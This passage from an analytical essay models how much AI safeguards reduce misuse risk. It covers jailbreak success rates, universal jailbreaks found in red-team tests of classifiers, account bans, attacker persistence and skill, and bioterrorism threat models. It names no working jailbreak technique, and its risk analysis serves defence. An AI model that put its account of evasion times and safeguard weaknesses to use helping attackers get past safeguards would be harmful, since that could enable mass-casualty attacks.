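A single retry shrinks the 36,000-fold reduction to between 13-fold and 190-fold, and two retries shrink it to between 2-fold and 13-fold. Real attackers would do worse, because a failed step can use up materials and weeks of work, and they may not discover the failure until much later. Still, an attacker who could repeat most of the 50 steps seems much more realistic than one who could repeat none.

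Independence between steps is harder to defend, given the paper's own concern with universal jailbreaks. If 60% of attackers get full detail on every step and the other 40% get half the detail on every step, the average quality of the answers is the same as before, but the probability of completing the process falls only from 7.7% to 4.6%. If one attacker in a thousand had a universal jailbreak and the rest faced the odds that independence implies, the reduction would be a little under 1,000-fold. A 36,000-fold reduction requires universal jailbreaks to be much rarer than one attacker in 36,000, and a sample of 183 active participants is too small to establish that.

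The calculation also assumes that the attacker can get help only from the AI model. Without it, the attacker has a 5% chance of completing each step and effectively no chance of completing all 50, so all of the risk comes from the model. In practice, an attacker might already know how to do some of the steps, or find them in a textbook. If the model's help matters for only 10 of the 50 steps, the classifiers' reduction is again eightfold. The unguarded model would then also provide less uplift, so this is partly a reason to think there was less risk to remove.

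Sharma and colleagues assume the step probabilities without deriving them from an experiment. Raising the probability for half-detailed answers from 50% to 80% shrinks the reduction to 26-fold, and lowering it to 20% increases the reduction to about 170 million-fold. Laboratory trials of AI assistance, which a later section covers, are a better source for these probabilities than a jailbreak test.

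Sharma and colleagues consider the 60/40 split conservative. It comes from the best of more than a hundred participants, who learned from the graders which answers had passed, and the grading gave high scores to some long answers that were not very useful. But the split may overstate how well the safeguards work. Participants earned their money at half the detail, so they had little incentive to get more. The prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic could not realistically have deployed it. The calculation gives good reason to think that partial, unreliable answers are much less useful for a long process than for a short one, but its figure of five orders of magnitude should not go into a risk estimate.

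### Later tests of the classifiers

Anthropic soon had evidence that universal jailbreaks of these classifiers exist. In February 2025 it invited the public to try to get a more practical version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The companion web page, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that was borderline universal. The other two got detailed answers to every question without a technique that Anthropic counted as universal, so a persistent attacker does not always need one.

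All 339 participants passed the first question and four passed the eighth, so on average 53% of those remaining passed each further question. These counts resemble the decline that q^k predicts, but a group in which most people had little chance and a few had a very good one could produce the same counts. The demo was also easier than a real campaign because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic notes that a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

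*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports further attacks on the older design and tests of three successors. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the older design, and four of them worked on all eight questions. The red-teamers estimated that those four took an average of 27 hours each to find. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, they found one high-risk jailbreak and no universal one against the final version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. That version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

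This is encouraging, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. At the older design's rates, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks, with a 32% chance of none, and 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with a 12% chance of one or none. These estimates treat attempts as independent and equally skilled, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties between some of the tests. A bounty program can also miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Participants found none for an intermediate version in 569,000 queries, but according to a footnote, experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

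Even a universal jailbreak may not give an attacker the full abilities of the unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreaks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. If a project depended on ten such questions, and errors were independent, the model would get all of them right 5% of the time without a jailbreak, 0.08% with the milder one and 0.001% with the other. Wrong answers would therefore leave the attacker with a chance of success something like q^k, even though the jailbreak got past the safeguards on every question. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less, so a developer cannot count on this protection lasting.

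Anthropic's more recent publications concern cyberattacks, but they treat breadth in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, a model it had released that month. The company rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because they limit what the attacker can do. In a draft severity scale that followed, Anthropic scores each jailbreak partly on how many distinct offensive tasks it works for. One reason it gives is that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack that needs several. The draft adds this score to three others, including one for capability gain, on a scale where each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last, so adding scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A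 jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating however broad it is, just as the added expected harm is zero when s is zero.

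## Attacker effort, account bans and giving up

The formulas in the last two sections fix the number of attempts in advance. In practice, that number depends on how much time, money and patience an attacker has, and on how quickly the developer bans the attacker's account. A safeguard that any determined attacker could eventually get past may still prevent harm if most attackers run out of time first.

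### Evasion as lost time

Clymer and colleagues turn this idea into an "uplift model" in a paper that AISI produced with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. The model is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Their example is a novice who tries to make a dangerous pathogen.

Suppose this novice has t weeks to spend. The probability of completing the attack is P_none(t) with no AI model, P_pre(t) with a model that has no safeguards, and P_post(t) with the safeguarded product. Attackers have different amounts of time, so the calculation averages each curve over f(t), the distribution of their time budgets. With A campaigns a year and harm D per success, the yearly expected harm is

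R_none = A × D × ∫ P_none(t) f(t) dt

without the model, and

R_post = A × D × ∫ P_post(t) f(t) dt

with the safeguarded product. The added expected harm is the difference:

U = R_post − R_none

The paper's equation for R_none contains P_pre where P_none belongs, which looks like a mistake. Taken literally, the equation would make U zero for a model with no safeguards and negative for most models with safeguards. It would also leave P_none, which the paper defines as an input, out of all the equations.

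Experts on the threat estimate A, D, f(t) and P_none, and they use dangerous capability evaluations to estimate P_pre. Nobody can observe P_post before deployment, so Clymer and colleagues derive it. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice would make each week to an unguarded model, and let E(r) be the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

P_post(r/Q + E(r)) = P_pre(r/Q)

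Without safeguards, an attacker who makes 10 requests a week has made 100 after 10 weeks. If evading the safeguards for those 100 requests takes another 10 weeks, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 20 weeks. Safeguards therefore shift the curve of success probability over time to the right. This most affects attackers who run out of time before they have made enough requests to have a useful chance of success.

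E(r) comes from the timed red-team test described in the first section. Red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, although a real attacker would need answers in the order the project requires. Every 24 hours, or after every three answered requests if that comes sooner, the developer fixes the weaknesses the red team has found, because experts in the example judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the developer measures the time lost to account bans separately and combines the results. Experts then adjust the result for illegal ways around a ban that the red team cannot try.

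The calculation rests on six assumptions:

1. A novice can cause large-scale harm only by spending at least two weeks on the project, the minimum that counts as a campaign.
2. A fixed number of campaigns take place each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Campaigns are independent of one another.
4. The AI model affects risk only by changing how much time the attack takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model, and merely spend longer on them.
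6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This works for some of them. If a jailbreak makes answers less accurate, as Cunningham and colleagues found, treating those answers as equal to an unguarded model's overstates the risk. The number of campaigns, A, is harder to make conservative, because raising it to allow for attackers whom the model draws in also raises the baseline that the developer subtracts.

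The limit on useful requests per day matters most when the developer fixes jailbreaks quickly. An attacker who can use only three answers a day gets little from a jailbreak that lasts a day, but an attacker who already knows what to ask could collect a hundred answers in an afternoon and work through them for months. Clymer and colleagues say that Q should be an upper bound partly for this reason, and they admit that their argument is hard to make for attacks that need only a few requests.

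### A small worked case

The following numbers are invented but fit the running example. No attacker can succeed in the first two weeks. After that, each further week adds 0.12 percentage points to the chance of success with an unguarded model and 0.02 points without one. Half of the attackers will spend 4 weeks on the project, and one in twenty will spend more than a year. In the last column, each attacker must spend 10 weeks finding a jailbreak, which then works for everything.

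| Share of attackers | Time budget | No model | Unguarded model | Safeguarded, 10 weeks of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 weeks | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0% |
| 30% | 12 weeks | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 15% | 22 weeks | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 62 weeks | 1.2% | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Average | | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.48% |

The unguarded model raises the average chance of success by one percentage point, which is s in the running example. With 50 attackers and $10 billion of harm per successful attack, the added expected harm, U, is $5 billion a year. Ten weeks of evasion lower the average chance of success to 0.48%, so U falls to 0.28% of $500 billion, or $1.4 billion.

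That figure is too low, because the first two groups do worse than they would with no model. Jailbreaking takes up all of the first group's time and leaves the second group only two weeks for the attack, which is too short for any chance of success. The subtraction counts their wasted time in the developer's favor. Some attackers may waste their time this way, but others would give up on the chatbot and work without it. If every attacker whom the model would slow down works without it, the added harm is $1.8 billion.

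| Evasion time | Added harm, equations as written | Added harm if attackers skip the model when it would slow them down |
|---|---|---|
| none | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 1 week | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 5 weeks | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 10 weeks | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 20 weeks | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 40 weeks | −$0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |

At 40 weeks, the equations imply that releasing the model makes the world safer than never building it. A developer who wants a conservative estimate should use the last column, which in effect keeps P_post at or above P_none.

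Calculating the risk also requires the spread of evasion times, not just their average. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, since some people find a jailbreak much sooner than others. Suppose half of the attackers find one immediately and the other half need 40 weeks. The average is 20 weeks, but the added harm is $2.65 billion, about three times what it would be if everyone needed exactly 20 weeks. A red-team report should therefore give the spread of times, especially the shortest ones.

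The effect of evasion time also depends on whether the attacker has to spend it once or repeatedly. If every week of useful work requires one week of evasion, the added harm in this example is $1.5 billion, close to the figure for a single delay of 10 weeks. But the most persistent attackers have a 3.5% chance of success with the recurring delay, compared with 6.0% with the single one, because the recurring delay grows with the length of the project. Doubling the single delay to 20 weeks lowers the harm to $0.9 billion, while doubling the recurring one lowers it to $0.5 billion. Developers who fix jailbreaks quickly turn a single delay into a recurring one, as long as attackers cannot stockpile answers.

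### Bans and replacement accounts

An account ban limits the number of attempts without anyone having to choose n in advance. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b. There are three possible results: success, with probability p; failure and a ban, with probability (1 − p)b; and failure without a ban, with probability (1 − p)(1 − b), which puts the attacker back where they started. If S is the probability of success before a ban, then

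S = p + (1 − p)(1 − b)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)b)

When p and b are small, this is close to p/(p + b), so the result depends on the ratio of the success rate to the ban rate.

| Ban rate b | S at p = 0.1% | S at p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 83% |

With a ban rate b of 1%, an attacker who never succeeds lasts 100 attempts on average, which is too few to make success likely when the success rate p is 0.1%. Halving p then nearly halves the added harm, from about $455 million a year in the running example to $238 million. With a ban rate of 0.01%, the attacker lasts 10,000 attempts on average and usually succeeds long before that, so halving p removes only about 8% of the harm. Doubling the ban rate could reduce harm as much as halving the success rate. For example, raising b from 1% to 2% also lowers S from 9.1% to 4.8%.

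Saturation is less complete here than with a fixed number of attempts. An attacker who made exactly 10,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.1% would almost certainly get help. If attackers instead last 10,000 attempts on average, 9% of them get no help, because some are banned early.

Even a large improvement in refusals may not help much if bans are rare. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If those shares were an attacker's chance of success on each attempt, and one failure in ten led to a ban, S would fall from 87% to 48%. If only one failure in a hundred led to a ban, S would fall from 99% to 90%. The tests cover the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also runs classifiers and other checks, so an attacker's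 true chance should be lower.

A banned attacker can open another account. With k accounts and independent results on each,

J = 1 − (1 − S)^k

At p = 0.1% and b = 1%, ten accounts raise J from 9.1% to 61%, and fifty raise it to 99%. Halving p lowers J to 39% with ten accounts, but only to 91% with fifty. The protection from bans therefore depends largely on how hard it is to get a new account. If a new account takes only an email address, each ban delays the attacker by a few minutes. Identity checks keep the number of accounts, k, small. So does software that recognises the same person behind a new account, which also tends to make the second account last less time than the first.

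The uplift model can also include bans, as an addition to E(r). The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average and is banned about b/p times, which is 1,000 attempts and 10 bans at these rates. If an attempt takes five minutes and replacing an account takes 16 hours of work, the attempts take 83 hours and the replacements 160, or about six working weeks in total. In this case the developer could add more delay by making accounts harder to replace than by making each attempt slower.

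The formula gives every failure the same chance of causing a ban, which is probably unrealistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated checks that look at several conversations together and can detect warning signs that no single exchange would reveal. With this kind of monitoring, b would start low and rise as suspicious requests accumulate. In the extreme case where every account lasts exactly 100 failures, halving p lowers the chance of success per account from 9.5% to 4.9%, almost the same result as before. Differences in skill between attackers matter more. If some attackers can disguise their requests well enough that b is close to zero for them, they will eventually succeed on a single account, even if the average ban rate is high.

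Developers cannot ban everyone after one refusal, because classifiers also block innocent users. At the 0.05% refusal rate of the latest classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested, someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts a year would be refused once every two years on average. About one such user in 200 would lose an account each year if 1% of refusals led to a ban, and 39% would if every refusal did. These calculations assume that errors are spread evenly over all users, but biologists and security researchers would probably encounter most of them.

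Some measures are milder than a ban. For users flagged as potentially high risk, OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. This harms a wrongly flagged user much less than losing an account would. It could also work better than a ban against some attackers, because they may not notice the restriction and so have no reason to open a new account. Suppose a flag cuts p from 0.1% to 0.01%, and an attacker who does not notice it makes 900 more attempts on the same account. J is then about 17%, compared with 61% for the attacker who responds to bans by working through ten accounts. An attacker who notices the flag will treat it as a ban and open a new account.

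### When attackers give up

With a fixed number of attempts, halving p reduces J by at most half. The reduction can be larger if the lower success rate also makes attackers give up.

Suppose attackers have a fair idea of p and expect to need about 1/p attempts. They begin only if they are willing to make that many. Suppose also that the share of attackers willing to make at least n attempts is proportional to n^(−a). (This a describes how attackers' patience varies; the earlier a described how requests vary in difficulty.) Halving p doubles the number of attempts needed, and the share of attackers who remain is

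(2/p)^(−a) / (1/p)^(−a) = 2^(−a)

At a = 1, half of the attackers remain, and halving p halves the risk. At a = 2, a quarter remain. At a = 0.5, where many attackers are very patient, 71% remain.

The parameter a is what economists call the elasticity of demand. A 1% rise in the cost of getting help lowers the number of willing attackers by about a%. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* similarly treats actors as weighing the value of a dangerous AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, so the number of willing actors grows as costs fall. RAND concludes that measures that raise the cost, such as export controls and rules on cloud access, delay this growth for a limited time. If the same is true of safeguards, the reduction in risk from attackers who give up this year is not permanent.

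The fall to a quarter depends heavily on attackers deciding in advance. Suppose instead that they all start, keep trying until their patience runs out, and need only one success. Everyone is willing to make at least 10 attempts, and the share willing to make at least n is (10/n)², so a is again 2 and the average limit is 20 attempts. At p = 0.1%, J is 1.9%, and halving p lowers it to 1.0%. J falls only by about half because almost all the successes come from people who succeed early, even though only one attacker in 10,000 would be willing to make 1,000 attempts.

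The two versions also give very different levels of risk. In the running example, the added expected harm is about $97 million a year if attackers start regardless of difficulty, but about $500,000 if only those willing to make 1,000 attempts start and all of them succeed. A developer who assumes that difficulty deters attackers before they start could therefore understate the risk by a factor of nearly 200. Real attackers do not know p, and someone who has read online that a chatbot is easy to fool may well start a project that a better-informed person would not.

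Luck matters less when the campaign needs many separate successes. An attacker who needs 100 answers, each taking 1/p attempts on average, needs an average of 100/p attempts, with a typical deviation of only about 10%. Such an attacker cannot rely on a lucky start, and the share who have enough patience does fall roughly as 2^(−a). A universal jailbreak makes luck matter again, because one early discovery can yield all 100 answers.

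The worked case shows the same effect with time budgets. Doubling the evasion time from 10 to 20 weeks halves the added harm, from $1.8 billion to $0.9 billion, and doubling it again to 40 weeks cuts the remaining harm by two-thirds. At 40 weeks, only attackers with a 62-week budget still gain anything from the model, and at 50 weeks they gain nothing either. The size of these reductions depends almost entirely on f(t), which Clymer and colleagues leave to the judgement of threat experts. Jailbreak tests can measure how long evasion takes but not how long an attacker would be willing to continue.

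### How long experts take

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the best-known measurements of evasion time. It compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. For both, AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that got answers to requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes of expert time, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

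In the worked case, this fortyfold increase would barely reduce the harm if every attacker were as good as AISI's experts. Seven hours is about a fifth of a working week, and even the least patient attackers had planned to spend four weeks, so adding it to each campaign lowers the added harm only from $5 billion to $4.88 billion a year, or a little over 2%. The safeguards reduce harm much more if novices are much slower. AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack, but gives no figure. If novices took 50 times as long, they would need about 10 weeks, and the added harm would be $1.8 billion a year. The risk estimate therefore depends mostly on the ratio between novice and expert times, which cannot be calculated from an expert's time alone.

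AISI's figure also leaves out part of E(r), because it measures only how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The uplift model requires the time to get every request in the campaign answered, including time lost when the developer fixes the jailbreak or bans the account. With the jailbreaks AISI found, however, the model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so attackers who had one would lose little answer quality.

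Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI does not claim that safeguards are improving everywhere. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Basic, widely available techniques still worked on some recent systems, and it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology, even from the same model. Experts could also very quickly remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likewise reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varies widely between models.

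Later figures for cyberattacks are roughly similar to the 7 hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, reports that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. Red-teamers took longer against the older classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested, an estimated 27 hours per universal jailbreak. All these times are short compared with a campaign of several months, although the tests covered different subjects and probably applied different standards of success.

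Hours of human work may also become a poor measure of effort as attackers automate the search. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers automate the search too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of running one A100 chip for 80 years. That figure measures the defender's effort. Estimating risk would also require the number of jailbreaks found and the computing time each one took. With an automated tool, each attempt would take an attacker very little time, so bans may become the main obstacle. If 1% of failed attempts led to a ban, a search with 10,000 failed attempts would use up about 100 accounts.

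## How many attackers there are, and how skilled

The running example assumes its 50 attackers are identical. Real attackers differ in how well they can jailbreak a model and in what they can do with its answers, and a few of them may account for most of the risk. Averaging over all attackers can therefore greatly underestimate the expected harm and overstate the benefit of halving the success rate.

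### A thousand novices and five skilled attackers

Suppose that 1,000 novices begin a campaign each year, each with an access probability J of 1% and an uplift s of 0.1%. Five skilled attackers also begin one, with J = 80% and s = 5%. The number of additional completed attacks a year is

novices: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01

skilled attackers: 5 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20

The five skilled attackers account for 95% of the 0.21 added attacks expected per year. At $10 billion per attack, the added expected harm is $2.1 billion a year.

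An analyst who knew only the averages would get a very different figure. The average J is 1.4% and the average s is 0.12%, so 1,005 average attackers would complete about 0.017 additional attacks a year, which is 12 times too low. The correct calculation is

average of (J × s) = (average J) × (average s) + covariance of J and s

The covariance is positive when the attackers who get help most often also gain the most from it. Here the covariance makes up more than 90% of the risk.

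Using averages also overstates how much safeguards reduce harm. Halving p halves the novices' J, from 1% to 0.5%. But 20% of the skilled attackers fail at present, and with equal odds on every attempt, halving p raises that share to its square root, 45%. Their J therefore falls only from 80% to 55%. Total harm falls by about a third, whereas it would halve if every attacker had the average J of 1.4%, which is in the proportional range.

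| Change | Attackers who get help each year | Additional attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 0.210 |
| p halves for novices only | 9.0 | 0.205 |
| p halves for skilled attackers only | 12.8 | 0.148 |
| p halves for everyone | 7.8 | 0.143 |

Blocking the jailbreaks that novices copy from the internet might reduce the number of attackers who get help by 36%, but the harm by only 2%. A fix that affects only skilled attackers would reduce the number who get help by 9% and the harm by 29%. A developer who compared the two fixes by how many attackers still get help would choose the one that prevents less harm.

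Protection against novices is still worthwhile. With no safeguards, everyone would get help, and the novices would complete one additional attack a year, compared with 0.25 for the skilled attackers. The existing safeguards have removed 83% of that combined harm, almost all of it from novices, which is why skilled attackers account for most of what remains.

The example also depends on how useful the model is to novices. If a more capable model raised their uplift from 0.1% to 2%, they would contribute as much as the skilled attackers, and halving p would remove 40% of the harm instead of 32%.

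An estimate of A, the number of attackers, is therefore of little use unless it is broken down by skill. Adding five skilled attackers to the original example would nearly double the harm, while adding 1,000 novices would increase it by 5%.

### Two kinds of skill

In this example, "skilled" covers two abilities, and an attacker may have one without the other. Skill at jailbreaking raises J, while skill in the relevant technical field raises b, the probability of completing the attack without the model, and can raise or lower the uplift.

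Uplift can never exceed 1 − b, so an expert who would succeed 95% of the time alone can gain at most five percentage points. A complete novice may gain very little too, because the model's help still leaves too many things that the novice cannot do. The largest uplift may go to people in between, who could do most of the project but are stuck on something that the model can explain. These invented numbers show the pattern:

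| Skill in the field | Chance without the model | Chance with its help | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.1 points | 11 |
| Some training | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 |
| Expert | 60% | 62% | 2 points | 1.03 |

The risk estimate uses uplift, and by that measure novices benefit least. The ratio makes them appear to benefit most because it falls steadily as skill rises.

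Suppose one attacker is good at jailbreaking but has no technical training (J = 80%, s = 0.1%), and another has the training but is bad at jailbreaking (J = 1%, s = 5%). The first attacker's campaign adds 0.0008 expected attacks, and the second's adds 0.0005. A partnership between the two, or a single attacker with both skills, would add 0.04, at least 50 times as much as either campaign alone.

The skills may well overlap, because an expert needs fewer answers from the model and is more likely to notice a wrong one. Knowledge of the field therefore raises J in any campaign that needs several correct answers. But professional red-teamers are skilled mostly in jailbreaking, so an analyst who combines their success rate with the uplift of trained scientists assumes that the skills overlap completely.

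### Why long projects favour powerful attackers

Sandberg and Nelson, in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), ask whether the greater biological risk comes from the many attackers with few resources or the few attackers with many. In their model, an attacker has to pass N steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. Attackers' power follows a power law, so there are far more weak attackers than powerful ones. The probability of passing each step follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve as power increases, staying near zero for weak attackers, then climbing steeply and leveling off near 100%.

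They find that if an event occurs, a powerful person or group is probably behind it, even though weak attackers are far more common. When fewer steps are needed, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source.

A small version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 weak attackers, who pass each step 10% of the time, 100 of middling power, who pass 50% of the time, and one powerful attacker, who passes 90% of the time. If all of them try, the expected number of successes is:

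| Steps | 10,000 weak attackers | 100 middling attackers | 1 powerful attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Weak attackers' advantage in numbers enters the calculation once, but their disadvantage in skill enters at every step. The ratio of their successes to the powerful attacker's is

10,000 × (0.1 / 0.9)^N

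which drops below 1 when N passes about 4.2. With five steps, the one powerful attacker is a likelier source of an attack than all 10,000 weak ones together.

With a continuous range of power, it is possible to find the likeliest attacker exactly. Let the number of attackers in a band around power x be proportional to x^(−g), where each band covers the same ratio of powers, and let the odds of passing a step be proportional to x^h, which makes the curve a sigmoid in the logarithm of x. Write q for the probability of passing one step. Expected successes are then proportional to x^(−g) × q^N. As the logarithm of x rises, the logarithm of q rises at the rate h(1 − q), so successes peak where N × h × (1 − q) = g, or

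q = 1 − g/(Nh)

The table matches g = 2 and h ≈ 0.95. With these values, the most likely attacker passes each step 30% of the time in a three-step project, 58% in a five-step project and 79% in a ten-step project. With one or two steps there is no peak, and the weakest attackers are the most likely source.

An AI model can help attackers complete some of the steps. Suppose its help makes two of the five steps certain to succeed. If everyone in the table had that help, weak attackers' successes would rise a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10, and middling attackers' successes would rise fourfold, from 3.1 to 12.5. The powerful attacker's successes would rise by less than a quarter. Weak attackers would account for about half of the additional successes.

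Safeguards restore a step for attackers who want the model's help. If getting past them is as hard as any other step, J is 10% for weak attackers, 50% for middling ones and 90% for the powerful one. The number of additional attacks then falls by 70%, and the weak attackers' share of them drops from 51% to 17%. As in the two-group case, safeguards work best against the least capable attackers, so most of the remaining risk comes from more capable ones.

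The table assumes that all steps are equally hard. When some are harder than others, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step does most to limit attackers. For example, an attacker who has a 90% chance of passing each of four steps and a 1% chance of passing a fifth has an overall chance of 0.66%. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise the overall chance to 1%, while one that raised the hard step from 1% to 10% would raise it to 6.6%. Good answers from a jailbroken model, even to many questions, are therefore weak evidence of uplift if the questions all concern the easy steps.

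Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that testing how a biological agent spreads is much harder than the other steps in developing it. To cause a global catastrophe, he says, an agent must be new to the people defending against it and must spread on its own. Its spread depends mostly on the environment, so its designer cannot calculate how it will spread and has to test it repeatedly. Montague puts this testing at tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. Only attackers with large resources could do it, which rules out individuals and very small groups. States have the resources but mostly prefer other ways to make war, so he considers large ideological organisations the most relevant threat.

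Montague also thinks that AI cannot remove this obstacle, because attackers lack data about the real world rather than computing power. In the four-factor formula, that would make s almost zero for novices in the very worst attacks. Their J would then hardly affect the risk of such attacks, however easily they could jailbreak a model.

Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says see weakly resourced people as most of the danger. In their abstract, they come closer to the opposite view, that the likely attacker is powerful unless the chain is short. All three agree that the hardest step matters most, and Montague's main addition is his claim about which step that is. He gives no measurements to support his multiples. His argument also applies mainly to new agents. He accepts that a known agent would avoid the testing problem, but argues that it would do less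 damage because defenders would already know how to respond. An attack that falls short of a global catastrophe could still kill a great many people, so I think his argument justifies lowering D, the harm per success, for weak attackers, but not leaving them out.

### Righetti's estimate by group

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives figures for different groups of attackers. It covers individuals and very small groups who try to cause an epidemic with a virus, and counts an attack as an epidemic if at least 10,000 people die.

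The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with a given education and enough money; the share who could make a virus in a laboratory; the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it; the yearly rate at which such people attempt an attack; the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic; and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti then changes some of the factors to represent a future AI system that passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, its help lets an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates make an influenza virus. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory.

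The last two rows of this table come from multiplying his central values, using a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
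| Tries per million people a year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.23% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |
| Share of the total risk | 74% → 21% | 20% → 61% | 7% → 18% |

The groups' figures add up to 0.16% a year without AI and 1.13% with it. Righetti's simulations, which draw each factor from a range, give 0.15% and 1.05%.

His own tables label the third factor, O, as the percentage who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", which is the reverse of the label used here. The text defines O as the operational success rate, and the totals support the text. If O were the share stopped, about 3.1 million people could carry out an attack with AI help and the yearly risk would be 2.7%. As a success rate, it gives 1.1 million people and 1.13%, close to his published 981,000 and 1.05%. (The executive summary has 33% for the two less expert groups,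 and one passage has 50%, but 26% fits the totals best.)

His first factor counts people, whereas A in the four-factor formula counts campaigns. If people who could succeed are no more likely to try than others with the same education, multiplying each group's size by its yearly rate of attempts gives about 2.6 campaigns a year without AI and 5.2 with it, far fewer than the 50 in the running example. People with PhDs start fewer than 2% of the campaigns but contribute 74% of the risk without AI, much like the five skilled attackers in the two-group case.

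AI changes which group matters most. Righetti concentrates on non-experts because a model adds little for someone who would probably succeed anyway. He estimates that AI doubles the PhDs' chance of making a virus and raises the graduates' elevenfold. The PhDs still gain more in percentage points. Their chance of making a virus and overcoming the practical obstacles rises from 13% to 26%, while the graduates' rises from 0.26% to 2.9%. The graduates contribute two-thirds of the added risk because they begin many more campaigns and because AI makes more of them try.

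Righetti doubles the yearly rate of attempts for graduates and others on the grounds that people who know AI improves their chances will be more willing to try. Without that doubling, the added risk in the table would be 0.52 percentage points instead of 0.97. Almost half of the added risk therefore comes from a judgement about motivation, which neither a jailbreak test nor a laboratory trial can check.

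The PhDs' share is just as sensitive. Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely as graduates to attempt an attack, partly because they know the option exists and partly because they are more likely to succeed. If they tried only as often as graduates, their share of the risk without AI would fall from 74% to 22%.

People within each group also vary widely in how long they will persist. Righetti assumes that the share of attackers who persist halves whenever the required effort doubles, which is the a = 1 case from the section on giving up. According to the survey medians he uses, graduates willing to spend at least a year account for 63% of the graduate group's chance of making a virus without AI. He expects that AI would raise the average substantially only if it helped people who would otherwise quit after three to six months.

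Because ability varies within groups, the factors are not independent. People who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually capable and should also do better than average outside it, so Righetti raises their practical success rate. AI weakens this selection effect because more ordinary people get through the laboratory stage. He assumes that this roughly cancels the help AI gives with planning, so he uses the same rate with and without AI.

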